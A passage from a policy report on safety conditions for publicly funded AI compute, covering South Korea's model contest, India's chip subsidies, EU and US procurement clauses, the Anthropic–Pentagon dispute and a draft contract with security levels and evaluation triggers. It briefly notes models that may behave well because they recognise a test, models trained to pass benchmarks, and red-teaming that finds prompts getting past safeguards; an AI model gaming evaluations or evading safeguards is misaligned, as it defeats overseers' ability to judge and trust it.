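The ministry was much stricter about independence. Teams must train their models themselves from freshly initialised weights, although they may use open-source code and designs. Naver Cloud wrote in its technical report that it had taken its video and audio encoders from an existing open model and left their weights unchanged. An encoder converts images or sound into a form that a language model can process. Naver later said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the system. The ministry did not consider this explanation because the evaluation had already ended.

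The rule also has a policy part, which requires a team to be able to control its model without interference from a foreign licence holder. Its ethical part requires the team to credit its sources and obey their licences, but does not cover how the finished model might affect people. The experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had cited other work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed.

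To check independence, the panel read each team's technical report and the log files from its training runs. Outside testers of commercial models rarely see such logs. The logs would also help a safety evaluator, for example by showing whether a developer noticed a dangerous ability during training and carried on. The ministry has therefore already obtained fairly deep access to the models' development, which it used to establish who had trained the weights.

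The ministry also changed its criteria between rounds. After Naver's exit, it considered scaling points by how much of its model a team had trained from scratch, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). In the second round, it kept the minimum standard for independence and raised one part of the expert score from 10 to 15 points to give more weight to practical use. It could have added a minimum standard for safety in the same revision.

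### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first-round results. Its main safety duties for large models, in Article 32, apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria set by the ministry. The provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report to the ministry on how it has carried out these duties. The article does not require an outside body to test the model, and it sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents.

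The threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, and the contest's models are probably well below it. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters. Even if all of them were active for every token, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 750 billion × 15 trillion = 6.8 × 10^25 operations. If the model is a mixture of experts, like its predecessor, the figure would be several times lower. A team using only 1,000 state-funded B200s would need almost three and a half years to reach the threshold.

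Other duties apply regardless of size. Companies must tell users that a product relies on generative AI and label its output, and they have extra duties if they offer AI for sensitive purposes such as medical care or hiring. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the prospect of losing their chips is a far stronger incentive for most Korean developers than the act.

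### India's tender for subsidised chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.2 billion), 44% of it for computing power. In August 2024 the mission invited private data-centre and cloud companies to join a panel of approved suppliers. These suppliers offer chips at agreed hourly prices, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time on them. The mission pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

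By January 2025, the mission had accepted ten companies with 18,693 chips, at an average price of about ₹116 an hour. Later rounds raised the total to around 38,000 chips by the end of that year. India thus gained access to this computing power without building a state supercomputer. As in the European gigafactories, the suppliers own the machines and the developers are their customers. But the mission also decides which users get the subsidy, so it could attach conditions to its approval without relying on suppliers to pass them on.

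The tender required the service to come from data centres in India. The government's standing rules for cloud suppliers also require them to keep public-sector data in the country, hold certification to ISO/IEC 27001 and pass an audit by a state testing body. A supplier's agreement with the mission determines how far these rules bind it when it rents chips to a start-up. The signed agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the mission can inspect a site itself or end a contract over weak security.

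Indian law fills some of the gaps. Under directions from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, data-centre and cloud companies must report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. They must also keep system logs for 180 days and, for at least five years, records of customers' verified names, ownership details and stated purpose for renting the service. The six-hour limit is much stricter than the 24 hours European data centres have to give an early warning. Like the European rules, the Indian directions cover attacks on computers, not the harm a finished model might do.

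### Computing time for Indian models

The mission supports developers of Indian foundation models through a separate call, which it opened on 30 January 2025. The call was for models trained on Indian data and suited to the country's needs, and the mission received 67 proposals in the first batch. In April it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large model for Indian languages, with 4,096 H100 chips for six months. By late 2025, it had selected twelve developers, including BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

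Sarvam's allocation was larger than each Korean team's current one. It comes to about 18 million GPU hours, theoretically enough for 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The direct subsidy was about ₹99 crore (₹990 million), or 40% of the estimated cost. According to Indian press reports in 2025, the government intended to take shares in supported start-ups in return for the rest of the cost. If it did so with Sarvam, it would have the same conflict of interest as Britain's Sovereign AI Unit.

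Sarvam presented two models at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and published their weights the following month under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. The larger one has 105 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the EU's threshold. BharatGen presented a 17-billion-parameter model at the same summit.

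In its release notes, Sarvam described its own safety training and testing. The training covered general and India-specific risks, and the testing used automated attacks to find prompts that got past the model's safeguards. The mission does not appear to have published a score sheet for the proposals, its agreement with Sarvam or the results of any official safety test. The agreement could contain milestones, government rights to use the model or a testing requirement, but outsiders cannot check whether Sarvam had to pass a test to keep its chips.

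The mission's safety arm, Safe and Trusted AI, has a budget of about ₹20 crore, or 0.2% of the total. It pays universities and companies to develop tools for tasks such as reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. The government announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute under this arm the same day it opened the call for models. The original chip tender came five months earlier, so the institute could not have had a part in it. Public descriptions of the model call do not give the institute a formal role in selecting developers or testing their models. In November 2025, the government's voluntary guidelines on AI governance proposed that the institute test AI systems and advise on risks.

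### Withholding the next round of chips

Under staged support, a developer can lose its support at every review. At €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the higher price assumed earlier for the gigafactories, 1,000 B200s for six months are worth about €20 million. This is more than a thousand times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. If better safety testing raised a team's chance of staying in the contest by one percentage point, the testing would be worth €200,000 to the team.

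The effect of safety testing depends on how the state uses the results. In the second Korean round, a slightly better safety score would barely have improved a team's chances, because the decisive gap was 3.2 points and safety was a small part of the total. With a pass mark, a team that failed the safety test would lose its chips however good its model was. This threat would be believable because the ministry removed Naver Cloud, a large company with a competitive model, even though this left the contest one team short.

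South Korea has completed two reviews and cut three teams, none of them officially for safety reasons. If every model was reasonably safe, there was no reason to cut any team on those grounds, and the low weight given to safety did no harm. But without separate safety scores or a description of the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether a risky model would have passed.

The ministry also agrees the criteria for each round with the teams, because it changes its goals every six months to keep up with AI progress. This helps it replace outdated tests, but it also gives the companies under review a say in how hard the tests are, and all of them would benefit from an easy safety test. The ministry could continue to consult the teams on usability and performance but let the AI Safety Institute set the safety minimum.

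Eliminated teams can also still win state support. The ministry let the teams it had cut in January apply for the vacant place without any penalty. Naver did not apply, but in September its cloud business won a different state project, to develop a cybersecurity model, beating a group led by SK Telecom. The ministry praised Naver's partnerships, technology and development strategy, according to The Korea Times (2026). A second chance is reasonable for a company that borrowed an encoder, but if a company had failed a safety test, the ministry would need to make its next award conditional on fixing the problem. Otherwise, the company could simply move to another programme. Such a condition would be particularly appropriate for a cybersecurity model, because the skills needed to find weaknesses in software are also useful to attackers.

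Timing limits what staged support can achieve. The Korean teams unveiled their first models in December and got their results in January. If a test reveals a dangerous ability after developers have published the weights, withholding chips affects only their next model. A review can prevent harm from the current model only if the state tests it before release and the agreement forbids publication until the team has passed. After the last round, the state can no longer threaten to withhold chips.

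India had fewer opportunities than South Korea to require testing, but probably more than one. It could have asked for a testing plan when it selected Sarvam. If the mission pays its share as developers use their hours, it could also have demanded results part-way through and stopped paying if they were bad, though its right to do so depends on the agreement, which is unpublished. India could get much of the benefit of the Korean system without a contest by dividing an allocation into instalments. For example, the mission could release the last quarter of the hours only after the safety institute had tested an early version of the model.

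Both governments can still change their terms. The Korean vice minister said in August that the ministry was considering a complete overhaul of the contest from 2027, possibly concentrating resources on fewer models so that they could compete with the world's best. Concentrating resources would make each developer more dependent on the state and the models more capable, so a safety minimum would be easier to enforce and more important. But if only one developer remained, the threat to withdraw support would be much less credible, because the government would have to abandon its own national model to carry it out.

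## Safety clauses in government contracts for AI systems

A public body that buys a finished AI system, such as a chatbot for its staff or software that sorts benefit claims, knows what the system is for and usually deals with a company that can change how the system behaves. A body that buys computing power often has neither advantage. Contracts for AI systems therefore tend to cover testing, audits and incidents in more detail than the published terms of the compute programmes, and some of their requirements would also work in a compute deal.

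### The EU model clauses

The European Commission publishes two sets of standard clauses that public buyers can attach to their contracts. *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is the full version, for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. A light version covers other systems. Both are optional, and the Commission calls the full version a working document that does not reflect its official position.

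Under the full version, the supplier must set up a risk management system before delivery and maintain it throughout the contract. It must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a buyer who wants a stricter limit has to write it into the contract.

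The supplier must test the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set in advance. If the buyer asks, it must run the tests in the buyer's own environment. It then hands over technical documentation that would let the buyer or a third party check compliance, including signed and dated test reports, known limitations and the computing resources used in training. It keeps the system's automatic logs for the length of the contract and gives them to the buyer at the end.

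The audit right is the strongest part. The buyer can audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any substantial modification of the system, and can send an independent auditor. The supplier must open its premises, make staff available for interviews and explain its risk management. The buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor and, unless the audit finds a breach, a reasonable fee for the supplier's time.

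If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable period for fixing them, and a supplier that misses it is automatically in default. The main contract and national law then determine whether the buyer can terminate, withhold payment or claim damages. However, the repair period applies where the supplier breaches "the obligations under this article", meaning the article on audits. Read literally, this provision would not put a supplier in default if it cooperated fully with an audit but had never tested its system. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a buyer who copies the text should correct it.

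The full version is weakest on incidents. The supplier's quality management system must include procedures for reporting serious incidents, but the clause doesn't specify a deadline or a recipient. A separate clause requires the supplier to act immediately, and to inform the buyer, when it has reason to think the system breaches the contract. That clause would cover a filter that stopped working, but not necessarily a system that harmed someone while meeting every agreed specification.

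The light version also covers risk management and data governance, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026), and the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes it as customisable to the buyer's needs. That flexibility could weaken it. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, which discusses the 2023 edition, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the light version. He also warned that if suppliers could assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, they might do so strategically to avoid the stricter clauses. The high-risk category depends mainly on what people use a system for, so a general-purpose chatbot would often get the light clauses.

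There is little evidence that public buyers use either version. The clauses are available in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Procurement of AI*. A contributor to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as rapidly becoming a source of best practice for private contracts, and Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* guides American lawyers through them. These are signs of interest, but none shows that a public authority has signed or enforced a contract containing the clauses.

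### US rules for buying AI

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to buy AI in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum covers a purchase from the first market research to the end of the contract. Its directives include performance monitoring and protection against dependence on one supplier (Digital Government Hub, *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). Agencies are supposed to secure terms that let them evaluate a system's performance and risks while they use it. The memorandum binds agencies, so a supplier has a duty only once an agency writes it into a contract.

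The second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", meaning truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on suppliers and directs agencies to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Agencies must ask for a model's acceptable use policy, among other documents. Under M-26-04, agencies should therefore know about the supplier's own restrictions before they sign, but are not expected to remove them.

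The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, turned these policies into a standard clause that went through two drafts in 2026. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and covered any contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June and took comments until 3 August (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

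GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials may add it to existing ones (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts on 6 November (Wiley Rein, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, is still to come.

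| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases of language-model systems that handle government data |
| Testing by the government | Automated tests at any time, with its own benchmarks | Right to automated tests kept |
| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
| Notice within 7 days | Changes that weaken safeguards or increase bias | Kept, for material changes |
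| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

### Testing and incident notice in the GSA clause

The testing right goes further than the EU's in that the government runs the tests itself. The March draft required the supplier to provide tools for running benchmarks automatically on the live system. It also let the government keep its questions and methods secret, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the tests, a problem in South Korea's contest. The list of test subjects includes safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could add alignment tests without amending the contract.

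The drafts allow only limited testing, though. The March draft covered the system as configured for government users, so officials would usually be testing a model that was already on the market. Under the June draft, suppliers also did not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets. Testers who can only ask a model questions can find many dangerous capabilities, but will find it harder to tell whether the model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

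Critics have objected more to what the government might test for than to testing itself. The final clause still mentions "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (*‘Hallelujah’*, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people and might become a pretext for rejecting a supplier. She supported testing for bias in itself. Her concern also applies to "safety", which GSA doesn't define in the list either. An agency can suspend a system at any time, so a supplier has little protection against a test it considers unfair.

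The March draft's rule on incidents was also more exact. It required the supplier to notify the federal cybersecurity agency and the contracting officer within 72 hours of discovering a suspected incident, send daily updates until it was resolved, and preserve logs for at least 90 days. The draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which mainly concerns threats to data and computer systems. A stolen password would count, but it is doubtful that a chatbot helping a user plan a poisoning would.

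PubKGroup reported that the June draft kept a requirement to give notice of incidents within 72 hours. According to Wiley Rein, the final clause sets a 72-hour deadline for telling the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. The final requirement is wider because it can cover a breach of any duty in the clause, but also narrower because a supplier can suffer an attack without violating the clause.

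The seven-day notice of weakened safeguards has no equivalent in the EU clauses and may be the most useful of these terms for AI safety. Developers update their models often, and a customer may not notice that a model now answers questions it used to refuse. But the supplier does not need permission, and the seven days in the March draft ran from when it identified the problem, so an agency could have been using a model with weaker safeguards for months before the period began.

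### Who has to pass the duties on

GSA found flow-down difficult too. The March draft made the main contractor responsible for any company whose AI system it used. In June, the agency proposed separate flow-down clauses for four roles: developing the model, hosting it, adapting it and delivering the finished product. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out that these duties would reach companies that might not be party to the government's contract.

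The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models (PSC (2026)). Someone who builds a product on a downloaded model typically has no contract with its developer beyond a public licence, so they cannot impose new duties on the developer. Nvidia proposed instead that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this principle. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them.

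This rule is sensible for a clause meant mainly to protect government data, but it would work badly for compute. A start-up that trains a model on a public supercomputer may never handle government data, so a flow-down clause copied from GSA would not cover the company that most needs to test its model. In a compute contract, the duties would have to apply to whoever uses the computing hours.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

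A buyer can also use a contract to remove a developer's safeguards. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, and the department pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

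The department argued that the law should set the limits on military operations and that suppliers should not be able to add their own. It said it would not let a company dictate the terms of operational decisions. It also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of a person's life.

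Since the department denied wanting either use, the dispute was largely about who would decide the unclear cases. The department has a good argument that elected governments should make military decisions, and that a commander cannot consult a software company's policy team during an operation. But "any lawful use" gives little protection where the law doesn't address a use or where the department's own lawyers interpret the law. Amodei's surveillance example is one such case, because buying the data is lawful.

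Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude it from defence work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

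Anthropic sued in March, and the early rulings were split. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. For the time being, Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on Defense Department contracts. Neither ruling settled whether a buyer may punish a supplier for insisting on its own restrictions.

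GSA published its March draft about a week after the break, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) also notes. The draft would have extended the department's position to civilian agencies. It gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier would therefore have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy. It would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, so it could have left in place refusals that the model had learned in training.

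By June, the agency had narrowed the broad licence. Crowell & Moring reports that the second draft limited government use to the purposes and scope of each contract. The final clause still overrides conflicting supplier policies, including usage policies, and terms of service. How often such conflicts arise will depend on the scope that agencies write into their orders.

A compute programme could include a similar requirement, such as giving free hours only to developers that license their models to the state for any lawful purpose. Such a term could undermine a safety condition in the same agreement. Suppose a required test shows that a model can write working malware, and the developer adds a filter to block such requests. Under a ban on refusals like the one in GSA's March draft, the filter might breach the agreement. An agreement with both terms would have to exempt safeguards that developers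 add in response to test results.

### Which clauses transfer to compute

A clause from these contracts can work in a compute deal if one of the signatories can carry it out and if it can be written without knowing the finished system. The table applies these two conditions to the main clauses.

| Clause for AI systems | Does it transfer? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit with site access and interviews (EU) | Yes | The operator opens its security and user screening to audit; developers need a separate clause |
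| Default if the supplier does not fix defects in time (EU) | Yes | The period must end while the user still needs computing hours |
| Incident notice within 72 hours (GSA drafts) | Yes | Operators report intrusions, developers report harm caused by their models |
| Automatic logs (EU) | Yes | Records of users and training runs replace records of the system's outputs |
| Suspension at any time (GSA) | Yes | The state suspends computing hours instead of use of the model |
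| Automated government tests (GSA) | Partly | The developer must supply a model before release, since there is no live system |
| Notice of weakened safeguards (GSA) | Partly | The duty must outlast the allocation |
| Cap on liability at 25% of the order (GSA) | Partly | The cap needs a value for free hours |
| Flow-down to companies that handle government data (GSA) | No | Duties follow the computing hours |
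| Risk management and accuracy for an intended purpose (EU) | No | The buyer lists capabilities to test for, whatever the model's purpose |

The audit right needs the least rewriting because a data centre is a fixed place with staff, records and equipment to inspect. One audit of the operator can also protect all its users. Auditing every developer would cost far more, and under the EU clause the state would normally pay most of that cost. A computing centre with hundreds of small projects could reasonably limit the right to audit developers to those with the largest allocations.

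A 72-hour deadline would often add little for operators, because European and Indian rules already require a first report sooner. It would add more for developers whose models fall outside the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, but the contract would need to define an incident to include harm done with a model.

Logging and suspension clauses transfer well to contracts for computing power because the operator controls both directly. From usage records, the operator can tell that a project has strayed from its approved purpose, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous.

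Government testing is harder to apply to computing centres than to chatbot purchases. An agency that has bought a chatbot can run its benchmarks whenever it likes, because the supplier keeps the service running. A computing centre has no such service to test, so it would need a copy of the model or temporary access to it, at a point in training that the access terms specify. If evaluators work on the centre's own machine while the weights are still there, they could test the model more thoroughly than GSA does, by examining the weights as well as the answers.

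The liability clause, which caps liability at a quarter of the order's value, would lose its effect if copied into a programme that allocates compute for free. The cap on a $10 million order is $2.5 million, but the cap on a free allocation of any size would be zero. The programme would first have to assign a price to the compute hours, such as the market rate on the day of the award.

The EU's duties on risk management and accuracy fail the test because they depend on an intended purpose, which may be unknown when the contract is for computing power. A city that buys software to prioritise building inspections can describe the purpose in a paragraph and use it to decide how to test the software. A centre that sells or grants computing time may know only that the user plans to train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole racks may not know even that. The clause on foreseeable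 misuse doesn't solve the problem, because the EU clauses define misuse as a departure from the intended purpose, and it is hard to say what would count as a departure for a model meant to answer any question.

A computing centre could try to use the project description in a grant application as the intended purpose. This would work for a narrow model, such as one that reads medical scans, where the centre could agree accuracy levels with the developer. It would work badly for a general-purpose model. The developer could truthfully describe the goal as better translation between European languages, but the same training could also make the model better at writing malware.

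## Drafting the clauses for compute, and the objections

### Published proposals

Researchers have been asking governments to attach safety conditions to public compute since at least 2022. Some would apply the conditions to the people who train models, and others to the data centers used for training.

The most detailed proposal for users came before the NAIRR existed. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) asked the task force designing the NAIRR to make a project's duties grow with its compute allocation. Users with small allocations would describe their intended use and sign a code of conduct, and the NAIRR would do spot checks. The largest projects would follow the US government's AI risk framework, go through a longer review and have a policy on publishing the model. They might also have to accept external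 audits or red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Heim and Anderljung based the duties mainly on compute because a project's stated purpose reveals too little, since a tool for discovering drugs, for example, can also design toxic substances.

A group of AI governance experts suggested a similar "tiered" approach to the British government in *Future of compute review*. Bas and Acelas want reviewers of large EuroHPC projects to check that each one follows the AI Act and carries no unacceptable risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. For higher-risk projects, they suggest that EuroHPC record the research group and a general description of what it uses the compute for.

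The proposals for buildings usually offer incentives other than money. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, propose special zones where the EU would approve large data centres within, say, 120 days. The current average is more than 48 months. Developers and operators would make security commitments in return for fast permits and partly subsidised power. The American think tank IFP proposes much the same exchange for US sites of at least 5 gigawatts. It argues that a company that pays for protection against state-backed hackers risks falling behind its competitors, so the government should make security worth the cost.

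*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) calls for more than any of these. It proposes making independent evaluation a condition of every grant, loan or procurement contract that funds an AI system, with the cost included in the project's budget. It also proposes that evaluators study a system's effects on people rather than the model. This approach suits a system already in use better than a model still in training.

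### Four obligations in one contract

Suppose a state buys computing time from a private operator and passes it on to developers, free or at a discount. The purchase contract binds the operator, and the access terms bind the developers. The table shows one way to divide the four obligations between them. An "H100-hour" is one hour on one H100-equivalent.

| | Security | Evaluation access | Incident reporting | Alignment testing |
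|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party bound | Operator | Developer | Operator for intrusions, developer for its models | Developer |
| Trigger | Start of service, for the whole site | 7 million H100-hours, or a sensitive purpose | Reasonable grounds to suspect an incident | 700,000 H100-hours, or a sensitive purpose |
| Evidence | Report by an independent team that has attacked the site | Evaluator's signed report | Notices and preserved logs | All test results, methods and relevant training data |
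| Deadline | Before the first payment, then yearly | At 80% of the hours, and 45 days before release | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month | 45 days before release |
| Remedy | Payment withheld, then termination | Last fifth of the hours withheld; value of all hours repaid if the developer releases the model untested | Suspension and fixed damages | Last fifth of the hours withheld; repayment for false results |

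The figures are starting points for negotiation. A buyer in the EU would also have to describe the purchase as computing time for training models under these conditions, to strengthen the conditions' link to the subject matter of the contract.

The state needs to announce the access terms in the tender so that the operator can plan for them. For example, the operator has to let evaluators into the site and stop a job when the state suspends a user. The developer's duties must continue after its compute hours run out, perhaps for three years, because most of the harm a model could do comes after training.

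### Security: choosing a level

A clause requiring "appropriate security" is too vague to enforce, but a contract can cite a scale published by RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a site should be able to stop.

Several European proposals use the scale. *AI data centres in Europe*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, divides computing work into three tiers. The Future Society's *Future-Proofing EU AI Gigafactories* (2026) would allow levels 2 to 3 for less sensitive work but calls for at least one gigafactory dedicated to levels 4 to 5. Juijn and Janků, in *Delivering the EU’s AI Continent Action Plan*, ask for one gigafactory at level 4.

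| RAND level | Attacker the site should stop | Attacker's rough budget | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Most commercial work, at levels 1 to 2 (CFG) |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Training large models, at levels 2 to 3 (CFG) |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Minimum for sites above 50 megawatts (Shamir and Negele) |
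| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | One gigafactory (Juijn and Janků) |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | The largest sites, at levels 4 to 5 (Shamir and Negele) |

Shamir and Negele recommend level 3 and above as protection against sophisticated states. By RAND's definition, though, level 3 is only meant to stop criminals and insiders, so a buyer worried about foreign intelligence services needs level 4. Juijn and Janků wrote that leading AI developers had not yet reached level 4. A tender that required it everywhere from the first day might attract no credible bids.

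A reasonable compromise is to require the whole site to reach level 3 before the first payment, and a closed-off section to reach level 4 by a fixed date. Developers would have to use that section for the largest models. A single dedicated site, as The Future Society proposes, would probably be cheaper to defend, but developers elsewhere would have to move their most sensitive work to it.

The contract should define a site's size in chips rather than megawatts. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier for Paducah, a 25,000-unit gigafactory would draw about 35 megawatts, and less with newer chips. That is below Shamir and Negele's 50-megawatt limit, but the site could train a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold in under two weeks.

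CFG lists examples of controls for each tier. The basic tier includes encrypted weights and security training for staff, and the middle tier adds automatic detection of unusual activity and regular attempts by hired testers to break in. The top tier has security measures built into the hardware, staff vetting by intelligence agencies and limits on uploads. Upload limits work because weights are large files. A model with 400 billion parameters is about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the site's outgoing connection carried only 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 74 days to copy the model over it.

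The operator should have to prove that such controls work. The buyer could place a dummy model on the machine and pay an independent team to try to steal it. Shamir and Negele suggest a yearly assessment against the attack methods in RAND's report, overseen by the authority that approves the sites or by the EU's AI Office. If the team succeeds, the operator might get 60 days to fix the weakness and pass a new test before the buyer stops paying. Bidders should also be allowed to rely on an equivalent standard, as EU law requires for labels.

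### Which projects face the heavier duties

A computing centre knows how many hours it is granting before training begins, so the size of the allocation is a convenient trigger. A cluster of 25,000 H100-equivalents needs 12 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which is roughly 7 million H100-hours. The total is the same however many chips share the work. A tenth of it, 700,000 hours, could trigger lighter duties.

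| Project | H100-hours | Operations | Above 700,000 hours? | Above 7 million hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with 40 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens | 17 | 2.4 × 10^19 | No | No |
| Largest EuroHPC Fast Lane allocation | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Full award from Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| EUROPA's prize, estimated from two machines | 6.2 million | 9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
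| Korean team with 1,000 B200s for six months | 10 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Sarvam's allocation in India | 18 million | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The trigger covers some projects unnecessarily. Sarvam's main training run for its larger model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, far less than the company's allocation allowed. A developer in that position could ask for an exemption if it showed in advance how it would divide its allocated hours between models. The trigger can also miss powerful models, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute.

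Heim and Anderljung therefore suggest setting thresholds as a fraction of the compute used for the most advanced models, with lower thresholds for fields such as protein folding. The 7-million-hour trigger is about 2% of the estimated compute for Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. A programme should review its trigger every year, whether the trigger is a fraction or a fixed figure.

Splitting a run is the easiest way to avoid the trigger. A company that needs 8 million hours could apply for 4 million at each of two centres, or submit two applications through different subsidiaries. The access terms can prevent this by applying the trigger to the total public hours that a company and its affiliates receive for the same model within two years, which would require the centres to share their records.

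A harder case is a developer that does 95% of the training on its own chips and brings the unfinished model to a public machine for the last 5%. The developer would have to declare how much compute it had already used, and the centre would count that towards the trigger. But the centre should count only the developer's own earlier training. If it also counted other companies' training, a student adapting Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model to Estonian would face the full set of duties.

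This exception leaves fine-tuning outside the trigger, and no sensible size limit would catch a project as small as the first one in the table. EU rules have a similar gap. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The draft therefore also has a trigger for sensitive purposes, which would cover plans to weaken a model's safeguards, train on sensitive biological data, or build tools for cyberattacks, whatever the project's size.

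An applicant can lie about the purpose. The centre could demand repayment and refuse future applications, but only if it discovered the lie. For small projects, the spot checks that Heim and Anderljung recommend are probably the best available protection.

### Evaluation access: depth, timing, secrecy and cost

The evaluator should be a public institute or a company that the state chooses. Its staff would need the model's weights, a version from before the developer added safeguards, and the records of the training run. Someone who can only send questions to the finished model may think it is harmless when a filter is blocking its harmful answers. With the weights, evaluators can also fine-tune the model to see which dangerous abilities a user could bring out.

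They could do this work on the machine where the developer trained the model, or on the secure cluster that Bas and Acelas propose for such detailed access. Bas and Acelas also propose credits for testing models that developers will make available only remotely.

The first test would come when the developer has used 80% of its hours. Evaluators would get access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and the centre would then provide the remaining hours. The developer would hand over the final model 45 days before release. Evaluators would have 30 days to test it, leaving 15 days for the developer to respond. If evaluators needed longer through no fault of the developer, the developer could release the model anyway. Without that rule, a shortage of evaluators could block a company's release for months.

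A 45-day wait is long in a field where companies release models every few weeks. It could be shorter for a minor update, as long as the developer first gave the evaluators evidence of how much the model had changed.

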